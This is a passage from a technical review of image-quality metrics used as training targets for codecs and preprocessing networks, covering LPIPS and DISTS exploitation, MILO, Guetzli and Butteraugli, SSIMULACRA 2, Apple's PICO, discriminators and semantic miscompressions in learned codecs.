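A related fault appeared in a network that reconstructs pictures from very little light. *Low Photon Budget Phase Retrieval with Perceptual Loss Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measured how a VGG-based loss responds to disturbances at different spatial frequencies, or how finely a pattern repeats. The response was irregular at the frequency of an artefact that remained after training.

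### Preprocessing for LPIPS and DISTS

Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, altered pictures with a small neural network of 32,707 weights instead of the simple filters that raised VMAF in section 5. A differentiable imitation of JPEG compresses the altered picture, and the metric compares the result with the unaltered original. Training adjusts the network to improve the score. They trained it on 11,000 video frames and tested it on 1,500 frames from other videos.

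They did this for LPIPS, DISTS, VIF and HaarPSI, a metric that compares local brightness changes at several scales. They then showed 531 people pairs of JPEG pictures, one preprocessed and one not, and asked which was better.

| Metric | Largest gain | Average gain with real JPEG, quality 10 | Metric preferred preprocessing | People preferred preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 36.8% | 18.9% | 90.0% | 32.2% |
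| DISTS | 34.5% | 6.3% | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| VIF | 98.0% | 20.4% | 76.3% | 1.3% |
| HaarPSI | 22.6% | 2.0% | 57.5% | 17.9% |

The largest gains came with the imitation JPEG used in training. Ordinary JPEG software gave smaller gains, but all four metrics still improved on average. Siniukov and colleagues report that, in the viewer test, quality fell or stayed the same for most of the metrics. The percentages look worse than that, because in every row most people preferred the picture without preprocessing. The loss had no term for file size, so the network could have made the files larger, yet viewers still disliked the results.

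HaarPSI is a partial exception. Its score fell by 1 per cent on average on the pictures shown to viewers, so its row gives little evidence of what happens when the score rises. LPIPS and DISTS scores did not improve on high-contrast pictures and improved most on low-contrast ones, which suggests that the networks were adding contrast. HaarPSI scores did not improve on extremely bright pictures.

PSNR and SSIM were the best at revealing when another metric's score had been artificially raised, because their own scores generally fell as it rose. DISTS was a poor check on LPIPS, probably because the two are so similar.

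These results seem to conflict with section 4, where viewers preferred codecs trained on LPIPS and DISTS to one trained on mean absolute error. A likely explanation is that the same metric can be a good target for one system and a bad one for another, depending on what the system can change. A learned decoder can synthesise grass that resembles the original, which improves both scores and which viewers like. A preprocessing network has to work through a fixed JPEG decoder that cannot create texture, so exaggerating what is already there may be the easiest way left to improve the score.

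### Six metrics from one template

If metrics that judge pictures better also made better training targets, developers could choose a target by its correlation with human ratings. In September 2025, Jiabei Zhang and colleagues tested this link more directly in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*. They built six metrics on the DISTS formula. One used the original VGG-16, two used the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and two used CLIP-ViT and Swin, which are transformers, a type of network that relates distant parts of a picture to each other. The sixth used VGG-16 with random numbers for its internal weights and for α and β.

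All six metrics include the raw pixels, so none should entirely miss a difference between two images. The group measured their accuracy as judges by rank correlation with human ratings, averaged over four datasets. It then trained SwinIR, a network that enlarges pictures fourfold, on each metric, after a first stage on absolute error. It scored the enlarged pictures by averaging four no-reference metrics on a scale from 1 to 100.

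| Network inside the metric | Accuracy as a judge | Score as the only target | Score with pixel error and discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.37 | 62.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.37 | 62.53 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.53 | 61.11 |
| Swin | 0.750 | 57.85 | 62.05 |
| CLIP-ViT | 0.701 | 42.04 | 60.79 |
| VGG-16, random weights | 0.638 | 57.99 | 57.86 |

For comparison, training on absolute error alone scored 51.98, and the original photographs scored 64.36.

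The random network was the least accurate judge, but as the only target it did slightly better than ConvNeXt and Swin, and clearly better than ResNet-50 (57.99 against 54.37) and CLIP-ViT (42.04). Across the six metrics, the rank correlation between accuracy as a judge and success as a target is only 0.20.

One possible reason is that random filters preserve much of the information in a picture, even though they weight it badly. The DISTS paper cites earlier work in which a single layer with enough random filters could reproduce textures convincingly. Bad weights matter a great deal when a metric is used to rank different kinds of damage, but they may matter less when the network starts from a reasonable picture and the metric mostly serves to pull it closer to the original.

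Adding a discriminator removed most of the differences between the trained networks. When each of the five trained metrics was the only target, their results spanned 17 points. With a discriminator and a pixel-error term, they were within 2 points of each other, and the standard deviation across all six metrics, including the random network, fell from 5.863 to 1.555. The random network did not improve and ended up last. Adding pixel error without a discriminator made little difference to most of the metrics but raised CLIP-ViT, the worst target, from 42.04 to 52.86.

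Jiabei Zhang's group says that the link between how well a metric judges images and how well it works as a training target becomes even weaker with a discriminator, but the group's own averages don't fully support this. With both extra terms, the rank correlation between accuracy and the last column rises to 0.89. However, the scores of the trained metrics are so close that their order has little practical value, and six metrics are too few to settle the question.

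The enlarged pictures also had checkerboard patterns when the network was trained on the VGG metric, alone or with pixel error. The paper attributes such artefacts to metrics that discard information or to the complexity of deep networks. Only the second explanation fits here, because all six metrics keep the raw pixels. Adding the discriminator greatly reduced the checkerboards.

A more serious objection is that no viewers took part. Jiabei Zhang's group used no-reference metrics because of a reasonable concern that a full-reference one would favour networks trained on a similar measure. But no-reference metrics don't compare a picture with the original, so they can't penalise convincing detail that is wrong. One of the four, LIQE, scored several sets of enlarged pictures slightly above the original photographs. It also rated the CLIP-ViT pictures above the VGG ones, while the other three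 put CLIP-ViT far behind.

The details of the ranking and the size of the discriminator's benefit are therefore uncertain. The general finding is better supported, because Ding's group, using human viewers, also found almost no relation between a metric's accuracy as a judge and its value as a target.

### MILO

Some researchers now design metrics with optimisation in mind. *MILO* (Çoğalan, Bemana and colleagues, 2025) describes one that doesn't use a large classifier. A small network takes the original X and the processed picture Y at several sizes, from coarse to fine, and produces a mask M, which estimates how visible an error would be at each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The raw score is the average of M·|X − Y|, and a second, tiny network converts it to the scale of human ratings.

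MILO is thus an absolute error weighted by an adjustable mask. An exact copy has an error of zero, and colour or brightness shifts count wherever the mask is not close to zero. However, the mask depends on the processed picture, so unless training treats it as fixed, a network could lower its loss by producing pictures in which MILO scores errors as well hidden, even if those errors are larger. For example, an error of 10 under a mask of 0.6 gives a weighted error of 6, but an error of 12 under a mask of 0.4 gives only 4.8.

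MILO's training data contain no new human ratings. Çoğalan's group applied the distortions of KADID-10k to other photographs and scored the results with an ensemble of four metrics, including improved versions of LPIPS and DISTS. They then trained MILO to predict those scores. MILO does well on the usual test of a metric, which is rank correlation with human ratings. On PIPAL, a dataset in which most of the distortions come from neural networks, it reached a correlation of up to 0.711, compared with 0.626 for DISTS and 0.598 for LPIPS. It is also about five times as fast as either.

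To use MILO as a target, the group changes the weighting during training:

L = average of [(1 − α)(1 − M) + αM]·|X − Y|,

with α rising from 0 to 1. A pixel with a mask of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1 at the start and 0.9 at the end. Halfway through, every pixel has a weight of 0.5, and the loss is ordinary absolute error. The network therefore works first on the areas where errors are least visible, which the group considers easier, and then on the ones that matter most.

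Compared with training on absolute error, training with MILO lowered the LPIPS distance of heavily noisy pictures after denoising by about 25 per cent, while SSIM fell slightly, from 0.834 to 0.831. For motion deblurring, it improved LPIPS by 10 per cent and raised PSNR from 29.1 to 29.7 dB. The PSNR gain is more convincing than the LPIPS gains, which may only reflect what MILO learned from its training ensemble, since that ensemble includes a version of LPIPS.

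The denoising tests again showed that a metric can get worse at judging images but better as a training target. Training MILO on a million photographs instead of 10,000, with fewer distortions of each, lowered its correlation with human ratings on PIPAL from 0.708 to 0.690. Yet denoising results were better when this version was the target, at least as measured by LPIPS.

Çoğalan's group also used MILO to guide a diffusion model, a network that builds a picture by removing noise step by step. Scores on three no-reference metrics rose for denoising and enlarging pictures but fell for restoring faces, in one case from 0.758 to 0.693. The group thought the faces looked better and blamed the metrics, which are known to be unreliable for faces. That may be right, but the group used the same three metrics to judge the other two tasks.

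Çoğalan and colleagues note that the denoised and deblurred pictures look sharpened, with higher contrast, and suspect that the ensemble gives higher scores to sharp edges. They add that MILO does not give higher scores for contrast that comes from noise or blockiness. A similar preference led VMAF to score sharpened pictures higher, and only viewers could judge whether the extra sharpness from MILO is an improvement. The evidence for MILO as a training target consists of metric scores and the group's own inspection of the pictures.

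## Guetzli: an encoder that uses its metric only at high quality

Guetzli is a JPEG encoder that Google released in 2017. It encodes a picture many times, measures the damage each time with a metric called Butteraugli, and adjusts the encoding until the damage is just below a chosen limit. In a test at equal file size, viewers mostly preferred its pictures to ordinary JPEGs. However, Guetzli makes only high-quality files, and it can adjust only what the JPEG format allows.

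### What Butteraugli measures

Butteraugli estimates how visible the differences between two pictures are, so a lower score is better. *Guetzli* (Alakuijala, Obryk and colleagues, 2017) lists three facts about vision that Butteraugli models and most JPEG encoders ignore. The eye's colour receptors respond to overlapping ranges of light, so strong red and green hide changes in blue. Blue lettering, for example, is harder to see on yellow than on black. The eye also resolves less detail in blue than in red or green, and busy surroundings hide fine errors (contrast masking, section 3). In one landscape photograph, the model allowed up to six times coarser rounding in some areas than in others, and the smooth sky needed more precision than the trees and buildings.

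Many metrics average the error over the picture, but Guetzli's version of Butteraugli reports the largest local error. If 99 regions of a picture have an error of 0.1 and one has an error of 5, the average is only 0.149, but the maximum is 5, and an encoder can't lower that maximum by improving the other 99 regions. Cloudinary's *A Closer Look at Guetzli, Google’s New JPEG-Encoder* describes a photograph of a woman in front of a plain blue wall. Cloudinary, which sells image-processing services, found that its own encoder had compressed the face too much. DSSIM, a version of SSIM that averages over the picture, still gave a good score because the wall was nearly perfect, but Butteraugli detected the damage.

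### How the loop works

A JPEG encoder splits each colour channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 coefficients, which give the strengths of 64 wave patterns. It divides every coefficient by a step size from a quantisation table and rounds the result. With a step of 10, for example, a coefficient of 37 becomes 4, which the decoder restores as 40.

Guetzli first chooses the quantisation tables, which hold 192 step sizes and apply to the whole picture. Searching all possible tables would take far too long, so it tries a predefined set and picks one that brings the Butteraugli score to at most 97 per cent of the limit. This leaves a little room for the second stage, in which Guetzli sets individual coefficients to zero, because JPEG stores runs of zeros very compactly. The encoder ranks the coefficients in each block by importance, removes some of the least important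 ones, decodes the result and measures it again. It then adjusts the number removed in every block until the error is just below the limit everywhere. Zeroing provides most of the benefit, and tuning the tables as well makes the files only about 10 per cent smaller.

Alakuijala and colleagues also tried a method closer to neural-network training. They computed the derivative of an approximation of Butteraugli to find small coefficient changes that would offset earlier damage. Most of these changes were smaller than a rounding step, so a JPEG file couldn't store them.

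At the same Butteraugli score, Guetzli's files were 29 to 45 per cent smaller than those of two other JPEG encoders. *Announcing Guetzli* (Obryk and Alakuijala, 2017) advertised a saving of 35 per cent. These figures show that the loop optimises Butteraugli well, but they do not measure how the pictures look, as the Guetzli paper acknowledges.

### The viewer test

In a separate study, *Users prefer Guetzli JPEG over same-sized libjpeg* (2017), Guetzli's developers Alakuijala, Obryk and colleagues compressed 31 photographs with Guetzli at quality 94, which took about 2.6 bits per pixel. They then compressed each photograph with libjpeg, a standard encoder, at a setting that made the file at least as large as Guetzli's.

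Twenty-three people, mostly without experience of image compression, compared the two JPEGs of each picture on a calibrated screen. The original was on the left while the JPEGs alternated on the right, enlarged to twice their size. Participants clicked on the worst flaw in the version they liked less, or skipped the picture if they saw no difference. Of their 614 answers, 75 per cent favoured Guetzli. Counting every skipped comparison as a tie would lower that only to about 71.5 per cent.

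Everyone who judged "bees" preferred Guetzli's version, but only 22 per cent preferred its version of "cloth", apparently because a pair of pink goggles had lost detail. Cloudinary found a similar fault in another photograph, where Guetzli had erased fine, light-grey lines from some drapes. Both faults fit how Guetzli saves bits. Faint detail produces small coefficients, which are the easiest to remove.

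The test has some weaknesses. Google's developers ran it, and the participants, who knew only that they were comparing two compressors, were Google employees or people the developers knew. The test also compared whole encoders, and libjpeg made no search like Guetzli's. Some of the advantage may therefore come from searching at all, and the same search guided by squared error might also have beaten libjpeg. Still, Guetzli optimised Butteraugli hard and viewers liked the result, which was not the case for VIF or GMSD in section 4.

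### Why Guetzli refuses quality settings below 84

A user who asks Guetzli for quality 80 gets an error message about noticeable artefacts instead of a picture, along with an instruction to edit the source code if they want to continue. Even so, Google (2016) sets a target Butteraugli score in the code for every quality from 70 upwards, based on the median score of ordinary JPEGs at that quality. The targets are 2.20 for quality 80, 1.95 for quality 84 and 1.07 for quality 94, which was used in the viewer test.

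Google's developers tuned Butteraugli mostly on differences like those at JPEG qualities 90 to 95 and did not know how well it handled major damage, according to their description of the metric, *A tool for measuring perceived differences between images*. Cloudinary's *Detecting the psychovisual impact of compression related artifacts using SSIMULACRA* gives this as the reason for Guetzli's minimum quality setting of 84.

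That minimum is therefore somewhat below the range the developers tuned for. The viewer test used quality 94, well inside that range, so it supports Butteraugli as a target for nearly invisible damage but provides little evidence about quality 84. Site owners often want smaller files than Guetzli will make. The encoder is also slow, taking about a minute of processor time per megapixel, according to Google's page for the software, *Guetzli*.

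### What a JPEG file allows

The second limit comes from the file format. Every JPEG decoder turns the same coefficients into practically the same picture, so Guetzli can't adjust the decoder. It also doesn't filter the picture before encoding it, whereas libaom got most of its VMAF saving by sharpening the source first (section 5). Setting a coefficient to zero can only remove a pattern from a block, and rounding can strengthen one by at most half a quantization step.

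The ranking of coefficients narrows the search further. In a block with 30 non-zero coefficients, there are 2^30, or about a billion, ways to choose which ones to set to zero. Guetzli considers only how many to remove from the bottom of the ranking, which leaves 31 options. A whole picture has thousands of blocks, so the number of possible outcomes is still enormous, but every outcome is a version of the original with some patterns missing or slightly altered.

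The quality limit and the format limit protect against different failures. The quality limit keeps pictures in the range where the developers had checked Butteraugli's weights. But that limit is itself set as a Butteraugli score, so even a strict one can't prevent a change that Butteraugli misses completely. The format makes many such changes impossible.

Neither limit would help if the metric ignored a kind of damage that JPEG compression can cause. If Guetzli used the brightness-only metric from section 1, it could set every colour coefficient to zero, save a lot of space and return a grey picture without making the score worse. Butteraugli works in this loop partly because it measures colour differences.

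Both limits applied in the viewer test, so it can't show which matters more. Separating their effects would require testing Guetzli at low quality and a neural codec trained on Butteraugli at high quality.

### SSIMULACRA 2 and the CID22 ratings

Developers who want a metric for a wider range of quality need ratings that cover that range. Cloudinary had tried to validate its first metric, SSIMULACRA, on TID2013, but only two of that dataset's 24 distortions come from compression. Sneyers, Ben Baruch and Vaxman therefore built CID22, which they describe in *AIC-3 Contribution from Cloudinary*. It contains 250 original images and 21,903 compressed versions in six formats, including JPEG, WebP and AVIF. Nearly all the compressed versions range from medium quality to visually lossless.

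People recruited online gave 1.4 million answers in 2022. In one test they compared two compressed versions of a picture, switching between them in place beside the original. In the other they switched between the original and one compressed version and scored it from 0 to 10. The final scores are based on the assumption that a larger file from the same encoder never looks worse. Scores calculated without this assumption would have a rank correlation of only 0.74 with the published ones. The assumption is understandable because most pictures had few direct comparisons, but it means that rating larger files higher improves a metric's results somewhat.

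Sneyers and colleagues used these ratings to create SSIMULACRA 2. It builds on SSIM and compares pictures at six sizes in three colour channels. For each combination of size and channel, it makes three error maps: one for SSIM, one for false detail such as ringing, and one for detail lost to smoothing. It summarises each of the 54 maps twice, once by the average error and once by a measure that emphasises the largest errors. The score is a weighted sum of these 108 numbers. The group fitted the weights to ratings of 201 originals and their compressed versions. On the other 49 originals and their versions, the rank correlation between the score and viewers' ratings was 0.885.

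An encoder needs a metric that can compare versions of the same photograph, and CID22 can also test how well a metric does this. The second column of coefficients below measures how well the difference between a metric's scores for two versions matches the difference between viewers' scores.

| Metric | Across all pictures | Between versions of one original |
|---|---|---|
| SSIMULACRA 2 | 0.882 | 0.921 |
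| Butteraugli | 0.839 | 0.861 |
| VMAF | 0.816 | 0.789 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.755 | 0.797 |
| SSIMULACRA 1 | 0.718 | 0.892 |
| PSNR, brightness only | 0.625 | 0.826 |

SSIMULACRA 2 has an advantage here because most of these pictures were used to set its weights. More surprisingly, PSNR beats VMAF and MS-SSIM at comparing versions of the same photograph, even though it is the worst of the six metrics at scoring different photographs on one scale.

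The ratings also support Google's caution about Butteraugli. Its correlation with them is 0.839 on CID22, but only 0.664 on TID2013 and 0.543 on KADID-10k, where the damage is much heavier and mostly artificial. Sneyers and colleagues rate it very good for pictures that are close to visually lossless and very poor for those of very low quality.

They also found that Butteraugli sometimes gives a bad score to a picture that viewers like, but rarely a good score to one they dislike, while MS-SSIM does the opposite. For an encoder that stops at a score limit, the first mistake wastes some bits and the second leaves visible damage, so Butteraugli errs in the safer direction. However, none of these JPEGs came from Guetzli, and an encoder that optimises a metric is much more likely to produce pictures that score better than they deserve.

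### Which metrics still match viewers at high quality

In September 2025, Mohammadi and colleagues tested 27 metrics on the 300 rated pictures described in section 6, 50 of them from the learned codec JPEG AI. They split the pictures at one just-noticeable difference (JND) from the original, with 115 below and 185 above. The table gives rank correlations with viewers' ratings for some of the metrics.

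| Metric | All 300 pictures | Up to 1 JND | Above 1 JND |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVVDP | 0.960 | 0.852 | 0.893 |
| IW-SSIM | 0.944 | 0.867 | 0.825 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.929 | 0.873 | 0.768 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.927 | 0.855 | 0.763 |
| NLPD | 0.917 | 0.873 | 0.714 |
| SSIMULACRA 2 | 0.905 | 0.831 | 0.687 |
| Butteraugli | 0.893 | 0.857 | 0.640 |
| PSNR, brightness only | 0.812 | 0.784 | 0.400 |
| DISTS | 0.801 | 0.432 | 0.694 |

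Over all the pictures, CVVDP again had a significant lead, and IW-SSIM, a version of SSIM that weights some regions more heavily, was significantly better than the rest. Below the threshold, eight metrics scored between 0.85 and 0.88, too close to tell which was best from 115 pictures.

Butteraugli came fifth of the 27 below the threshold and 21st above it. This result, from a group outside Google, is good evidence for restricting it to high quality. SSIMULACRA 2 ranked only near the middle over all 300 pictures, although it had come first on CID22, which its designers had used to fit its weights.

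The paper states that correlations are generally lower for the milder damage, but its results show the reverse for 17 of the 27 metrics. DISTS, the best training target in section 4, is one of the exceptions and measures barely visible damage poorly. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that neural-network metrics do badly in this range because most of them were not trained on such pictures.

Predictions from CVVDP, the best metric, fell outside the margin of error of the viewers' ratings for 59 per cent of pictures, and Butteraugli's did so for 84 per cent. An encoder that aims for damage just below the threshold of visibility will therefore often miss that target, even if its metric ranks pictures well.

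The results are less reassuring for learned codecs. Mohammadi and colleagues found that accuracy varied considerably between codecs, and that predictions for JPEG AI deviated clearly from viewers' ratings. They did not publish separate correlations for JPEG AI. However, CVVDP did worse on the JPEG AI pictures in section 6 and failed as a training target for holographic displays in section 4. So a high correlation on nearly perfect pictures is a reasonable basis for using a metric in a JPEG encoder like Guetzli, but a weak one for training a neural decoder, which can change pictures in ways the JPEG format does not allow.

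## PICO: a codec trained on several losses at once

In May 2026 Apple published PICO (Perceptual Image Codec), a learned codec that can decode a 12-megapixel photograph on an iPhone 17 Pro Max in 150 milliseconds. Tatwawadi and colleagues trained it on squared error alone at first (section 2), then on six losses at once:

D = MSE + w₁·LPIPS + w₂·MS-SSIM + w₃·tiling + w₄·text + w₅·discriminator.

The weights w₁ to w₅ set how much each term counts.

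| Term | What it compares | Flaw it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Pixel values | Wrong brightness and colour, invented detail |
| LPIPS | Network features | Blur |
| MS-SSIM | Local contrast and structure | Loss of faint texture |
| Tiling | Pixel values at several resolutions | Colour steps between separately coded tiles |
| Text | Pixel values where there is lettering | Illegible letters |
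| Discriminator | Decoded pictures and real photographs | Anything that looks artificial |

Tatwawadi and colleagues explain why they combined squared error, LPIPS and MS-SSIM. They found that the discriminator greatly improves realism, but that it produces artefacts and invented detail without suitable pixel and perceptual losses. Using several such losses limits these problems better than using one, because training can no longer exploit the weakness of a single loss. Earlier sections suggest how this works. A checkerboard pattern that barely affects LPIPS still raises the squared error, and so does the unnatural skin colour that MS-SSIM penalises only lightly. Training on squared error encourages blur, which the other two losses penalise heavily.

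The mixed VMAF NEG loss in section 6 relied on the same idea. But when losses are added together, training can still make one of them worse whenever the weighted improvement in the others is larger, so how well the combination protects a picture depends on the weights.

### How a discriminator is trained

A discriminator takes a picture, or a patch of one, and returns the probability D that it is a real photograph. Mentzer, Toderici and colleagues (2020), in *High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression*, used one to train HiFiC, the codec that many later ones follow. They trained two networks against each other, with these losses:

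codec: λR + d(x, x̂) − β·log D(x̂, ŷ)

discriminator: −log(1 − D(x̂, ŷ)) − log D(x, ŷ).

Here x is the original, x̂ the decoded picture and ŷ the numbers stored in the file. The error d combines squared error and LPIPS, and β sets the discriminator's weight. The discriminator's loss falls when it gives originals a probability near 1 and decoded pictures a probability near 0. The codec's loss falls when the discriminator gives decoded pictures a high probability.

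Suppose a codec has started to fill lost texture with ripples, as the networks trained on GMSD and VSI did in section 4. Ripples appear in 50 per cent of its patches but only 1 per cent of real ones. The discriminator's loss is lowest when D for a rippled patch equals 0.01/(0.01 + 0.50), or about 0.02. The codec's penalty is then −log 0.02, or 3.9, for each rippled patch, compared with 0.4 for a patch without ripples. If ripples become as rare as they are in real photographs, D rises to 0.5 and the extra penalty disappears.

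GMSD would have kept rewarding those ripples throughout training. A discriminator keeps training on the codec's latest pictures, so the more the codec relies on a trick, the easier the trick is to detect. Chen's group kept retraining its imitation of VMAF for the same reason (section 6), but could only make it match VMAF, including VMAF's errors. A discriminator learns from real photographs instead, and needs no viewer ratings.

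This protection is limited because the discriminator can only learn distinctions that its network can represent, and a wrong detail need not lower D if it looks real. In HiFiC, the discriminator also receives ŷ, so it can learn to detect when a picture doesn't match its file, but it can't check details that the file doesn't specify.

*EGIC* (2023) compared discriminator designs by training codecs without the usual distortion terms, using street scenes at 0.092 bits per pixel. All the designs left artefacts, and a patch discriminator left the worst. *EGIC* describes this result as expected, because the patch discriminator was designed to check fine detail while an ordinary pixel loss handled the rest. PICO uses a larger version of that discriminator together with a pixel loss.

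A larger discriminator gives better guidance but makes training less stable, because PICO's small decoder can't always keep up. Tatwawadi's group therefore raised the discriminator's weight gradually, so that it had little influence before it had learned much.

HiFiC has visible faults even though it was trained with a discriminator, squared error and LPIPS together. In their own comparison, Tatwawadi and colleagues found that it adds patterns to smooth surfaces, sharpens edges too much, makes small text illegible and repeats patterns where the real texture is random. They were promoting a rival codec, but these faults are specific enough to check against the pictures. A discriminator is harder to exploit than GMSD because it adapts during training, but it doesn't prevent every fault.

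### Letters and tile boundaries

People notice even slight damage to lettering. The text term uses a ready-made text detector to find the letters. In those areas, the loss adds a heavy penalty on absolute pixel error and reduces the discriminator's influence. This makes sense because a letter can look realistic enough to pass the discriminator and still be the wrong letter.

To run faster, PICO divides a picture into tiles of 504 × 504 pixels, so that a phone's main processor can unpack one tile while its neural-network chip works on another. Each tile gets only a four-pixel margin from its neighbours. Tatwawadi's group found that the perceptual losses and the discriminator were mostly insensitive to gradual changes across a picture, so adjacent tiles came out in visibly different colours. The tiling term is meant to reduce these differences.

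Squared error registers such a shift but gives it too little weight. If one tile of a flat sky is 3 levels too bright and the next is 3 levels too dark, the PSNR is an excellent 38.6 dB, but there is a step of 6 levels along the straight edge between them. Random noise of the same strength would give the same PSNR and be much harder to see. The tiling term penalises the shift more than the noise because it measures absolute error at several resolutions. Averaging blocks of 8 × 8 pixels reduces the noise from 3 levels to about 0.4 but leaves the shift at 3.

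Both terms roughly halved the error they target. On about 100 pictures with small text, the average absolute error inside the lettering fell from 0.0093 to 0.0046. The slow colour error across tile boundaries fell from 0.0020 to 0.00097. These measures are close to what the two terms minimise, so the improvement mainly shows that training worked. Sample pictures at 0.20 bits per pixel are better evidence for the text term. Words that were unreadable without it are legible with it, although nobody tested this with a group of readers.

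The group published no such figures for the other terms. It claims that using several losses keeps the discriminator from exploiting any one of them. This is plausible and agrees with the experiments in section 6, but the only evidence from PICO itself is what the developers noticed during training.

### PICO against other codecs

Tatwawadi and colleagues ran their viewer study on Mabyduck, an independent platform that screened participants for colour blindness, contrast sensitivity and the ability to spot compression flaws. The 610 participants made 74,925 comparisons on photographs from three standard sets. Each time, they compared two compressed versions with the original, without knowing which codec had made either version. The images appeared at twofold magnification unless the participant changed it. The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate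 chess players from their wins and losses.

AV1, AV2, VVC, ECM and JPEG AI needed 2.3 to 3 times as many bits as PICO to reach the same score. AV1 and VVC are current video formats that can also store still pictures, and AV2 and ECM are their experimental successors.

The closest rivals were HiFiC, a related codec called MRIC, and C3-WD, which uses the Wasserstein distortion described at the end of this section. Their files were 20 to 40 per cent larger than PICO's at the same score. The paper's summary instead says PICO's files were 20 to 40 per cent smaller, which would be a somewhat bigger lead.

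PICO does badly on PSNR, as expected, since realism lowers PSNR (section 2). The codecs with the best PSNR needed two to three times PICO's bitrate to satisfy viewers equally well. Yet the developers relied on PSNR when they designed the network. They briefly trained about 1,000 candidate decoders on squared error and kept the 20 that needed the fewest bits for a given PSNR. They used perceptual metrics and visual inspection only for the final choice. Choosing among candidates that were all trained the same way is the more limited use of a metric described in section 1.

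The viewer study compared whole codecs, so it can't show how much of PICO's lead comes from its training loss. PICO's network is also better designed. Removing four of the network's features raised the bitrate needed for the same quality by 32 per cent, with quality measured by CMMD, a metric that compares collections of pictures. That increase is much smaller than the gap between PICO and JPEG AI, though the two figures are on different scales.

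An earlier test supports the view that the loss matters. Mentzer and colleagues compared HiFiC with a codec that used the same model for estimating file size but was trained on squared error alone. Viewers preferred HiFiC even when the other codec used 1.7 times as many bits. The test used only 20 photographs and the decoders differed somewhat, but its result agrees with that of Apple's much larger test.

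PICO loses its advantage on very simple synthetic pictures, such as cartoons, where it needs more bits than conventional codecs for similar quality.

### Sharp pictures of the wrong thing

The text and tiling terms exist because somebody saw smudged letters and mismatched tiles, so there is no term for a fault that nobody has noticed. Nora Hofer and Rainer Böhme at the University of Innsbruck have studied an easily overlooked fault in learned codecs, but they have not tested PICO for it.

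*A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (2024) defines a miscompression as an error that changes the meaning of a picture or of a detail in it. An error counts if it would make a person describe that part of the picture differently. A slightly darker tree in a forest doesn't count, but a purple bag that turns blue does. In other examples, an 8 engraved on a camera lens becomes a 6, a crescent-moon tattoo becomes a full moon, and people sitting on the grass in Paris disappear.

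In *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression*, Hofer and Böhme (2025) investigated how common this is. They compressed 1,563 photographs with six learned codecs at two quality settings. Three trained people spent ten months comparing the results with the originals and marked 18,019 miscompressions, leaving out changes that a viewer would expect from the visible damage nearby. The table gives the share of pictures with at least one miscompression.

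| Codec | Trained on | Low quality, about 0.25 bpp | High quality, about 0.75 bpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 hyperprior codec | Squared error | 47.4% | 3.2% |
| 2018 hyperprior codec | MS-SSIM | 53.6% | 15.2% |
| HiFiC | Squared error, LPIPS, discriminator | 69.2% | 23.9% |
| STF (built from transformers) | Squared error | 62.8% | 25.7% |
| CDC (diffusion decoder) | LPIPS and a diffusion loss | 49.4% | 20.1% |
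| JPEG AI | Squared error and MS-SSIM | 64.5% | 16.5% |

A codec can change meanings even when it is trained without a discriminator. STF, which was trained on squared error, had the highest share of changed meanings at high quality, and JPEG AI had the second highest at low quality.

The two hyperprior codecs have the same design, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the loss. At high quality, the one trained on MS-SSIM altered the meaning of nearly five times as many pictures as the one trained on squared error. Hofer (2026), in *The Role of Lossy Compression in Digital Image Forensics*, calls this a threefold increase, but the percentages imply more. But the codecs didn't hit their target bitrates exactly, and Hofer and Böhme warn that bitrate explains much of the variation. It may also explain the squared-error version's low figure. HiFiC is at a disadvantage because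 its settings target only 0.14 and 0.45 bits per pixel.

The percentages would be lower for photographs in general, because the researchers removed 912 pictures without people, signs, buildings or similar content. The judgements are also uncertain. When all three people examined the same pictures, they agreed on whether a picture contained a miscompression only 58 per cent of the time.

Miscompressions barely affect most metrics, because they typically cover only about 0.1 per cent of the pixels. If every pixel in such a patch were wrong by 100 levels and the rest of the picture were perfect, the MSE would be 10 and the PSNR 38 dB. A discriminator may also miss the error, since an engraved 6 looks as real as an engraved 8.

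Hofer compares the problem to a fault that David Kriesel exposed in office scanners in 2013. To save space, the scanners stored one image for characters that looked alike and reused it, sometimes printing a 6 as an 8. The manufacturer could correct that programming error. Miscompressions, however, come from how learned codecs fill in missing information, and no one can yet detect or prevent them reliably.

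Miscompressions also mislead people in a different way from ordinary compression damage. In *When the Codec Hallucinates*, Hofer and Böhme (2026) had 115 computer science students compare originals with altered versions and imagine that a friend had seen only the altered one. On a six-point scale, miscompressions raised the perceived risk of a misunderstanding by about one point. They also made participants about one point more inclined to blame deliberate editing and 0.7 points less inclined to blame compression or transmission errors. Ordinary JPEG damage had the opposite effect on all three. The researchers picked the examples by hand to show a range of severity, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

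PICO's viewers had the original for comparison, but an altered digit could have lowered PICO's score only if they noticed it. In the Innsbruck study, 36 per cent of participants saw no difference when open window shades in one picture were closed in the other, even though they had been told that the two pictures differed. A high score from viewers is therefore weak evidence that PICO preserves small details.

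PICO's text term should prevent some miscompressions of digits and letters, but it does nothing for faces. Hofer and Böhme cite work by Qiu and colleagues, who found that learned codecs tend to make African American faces look more Caucasian. *Conditional Hallucinations for Image Compression* (2024) lists small text, small faces and straight lines as content that needs pixel-by-pixel accuracy. It proposes a classifier that predicts, from the original image, how much invented detail people will accept. The classifier covers more than a text detector would, but it depends on people recognising which invented details matter.

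### Wasserstein distortion

A single metric can achieve much of what PICO gets from six terms. In *Good, Cheap, and Fast*, Ballé, Versari and colleagues (2024) trained the C3 codec on Wasserstein distortion, without a discriminator. It came close to HiFiC's quality with less than 1 per cent of the decoding computation. Encoding is slow because C3 trains a tiny decoder for each picture and stores it in the file, and using Wasserstein distortion made each training step about six times slower.

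Wasserstein distortion uses VGG features and raw pixels, like DISTS (section 7), but compares their statistics within local windows. Each window of a feature map has a mean μ and a standard deviation ν, and the distance between original x and decoded picture y is

d = √((μ_x − μ_y)² + (ν_x − ν_y)²).

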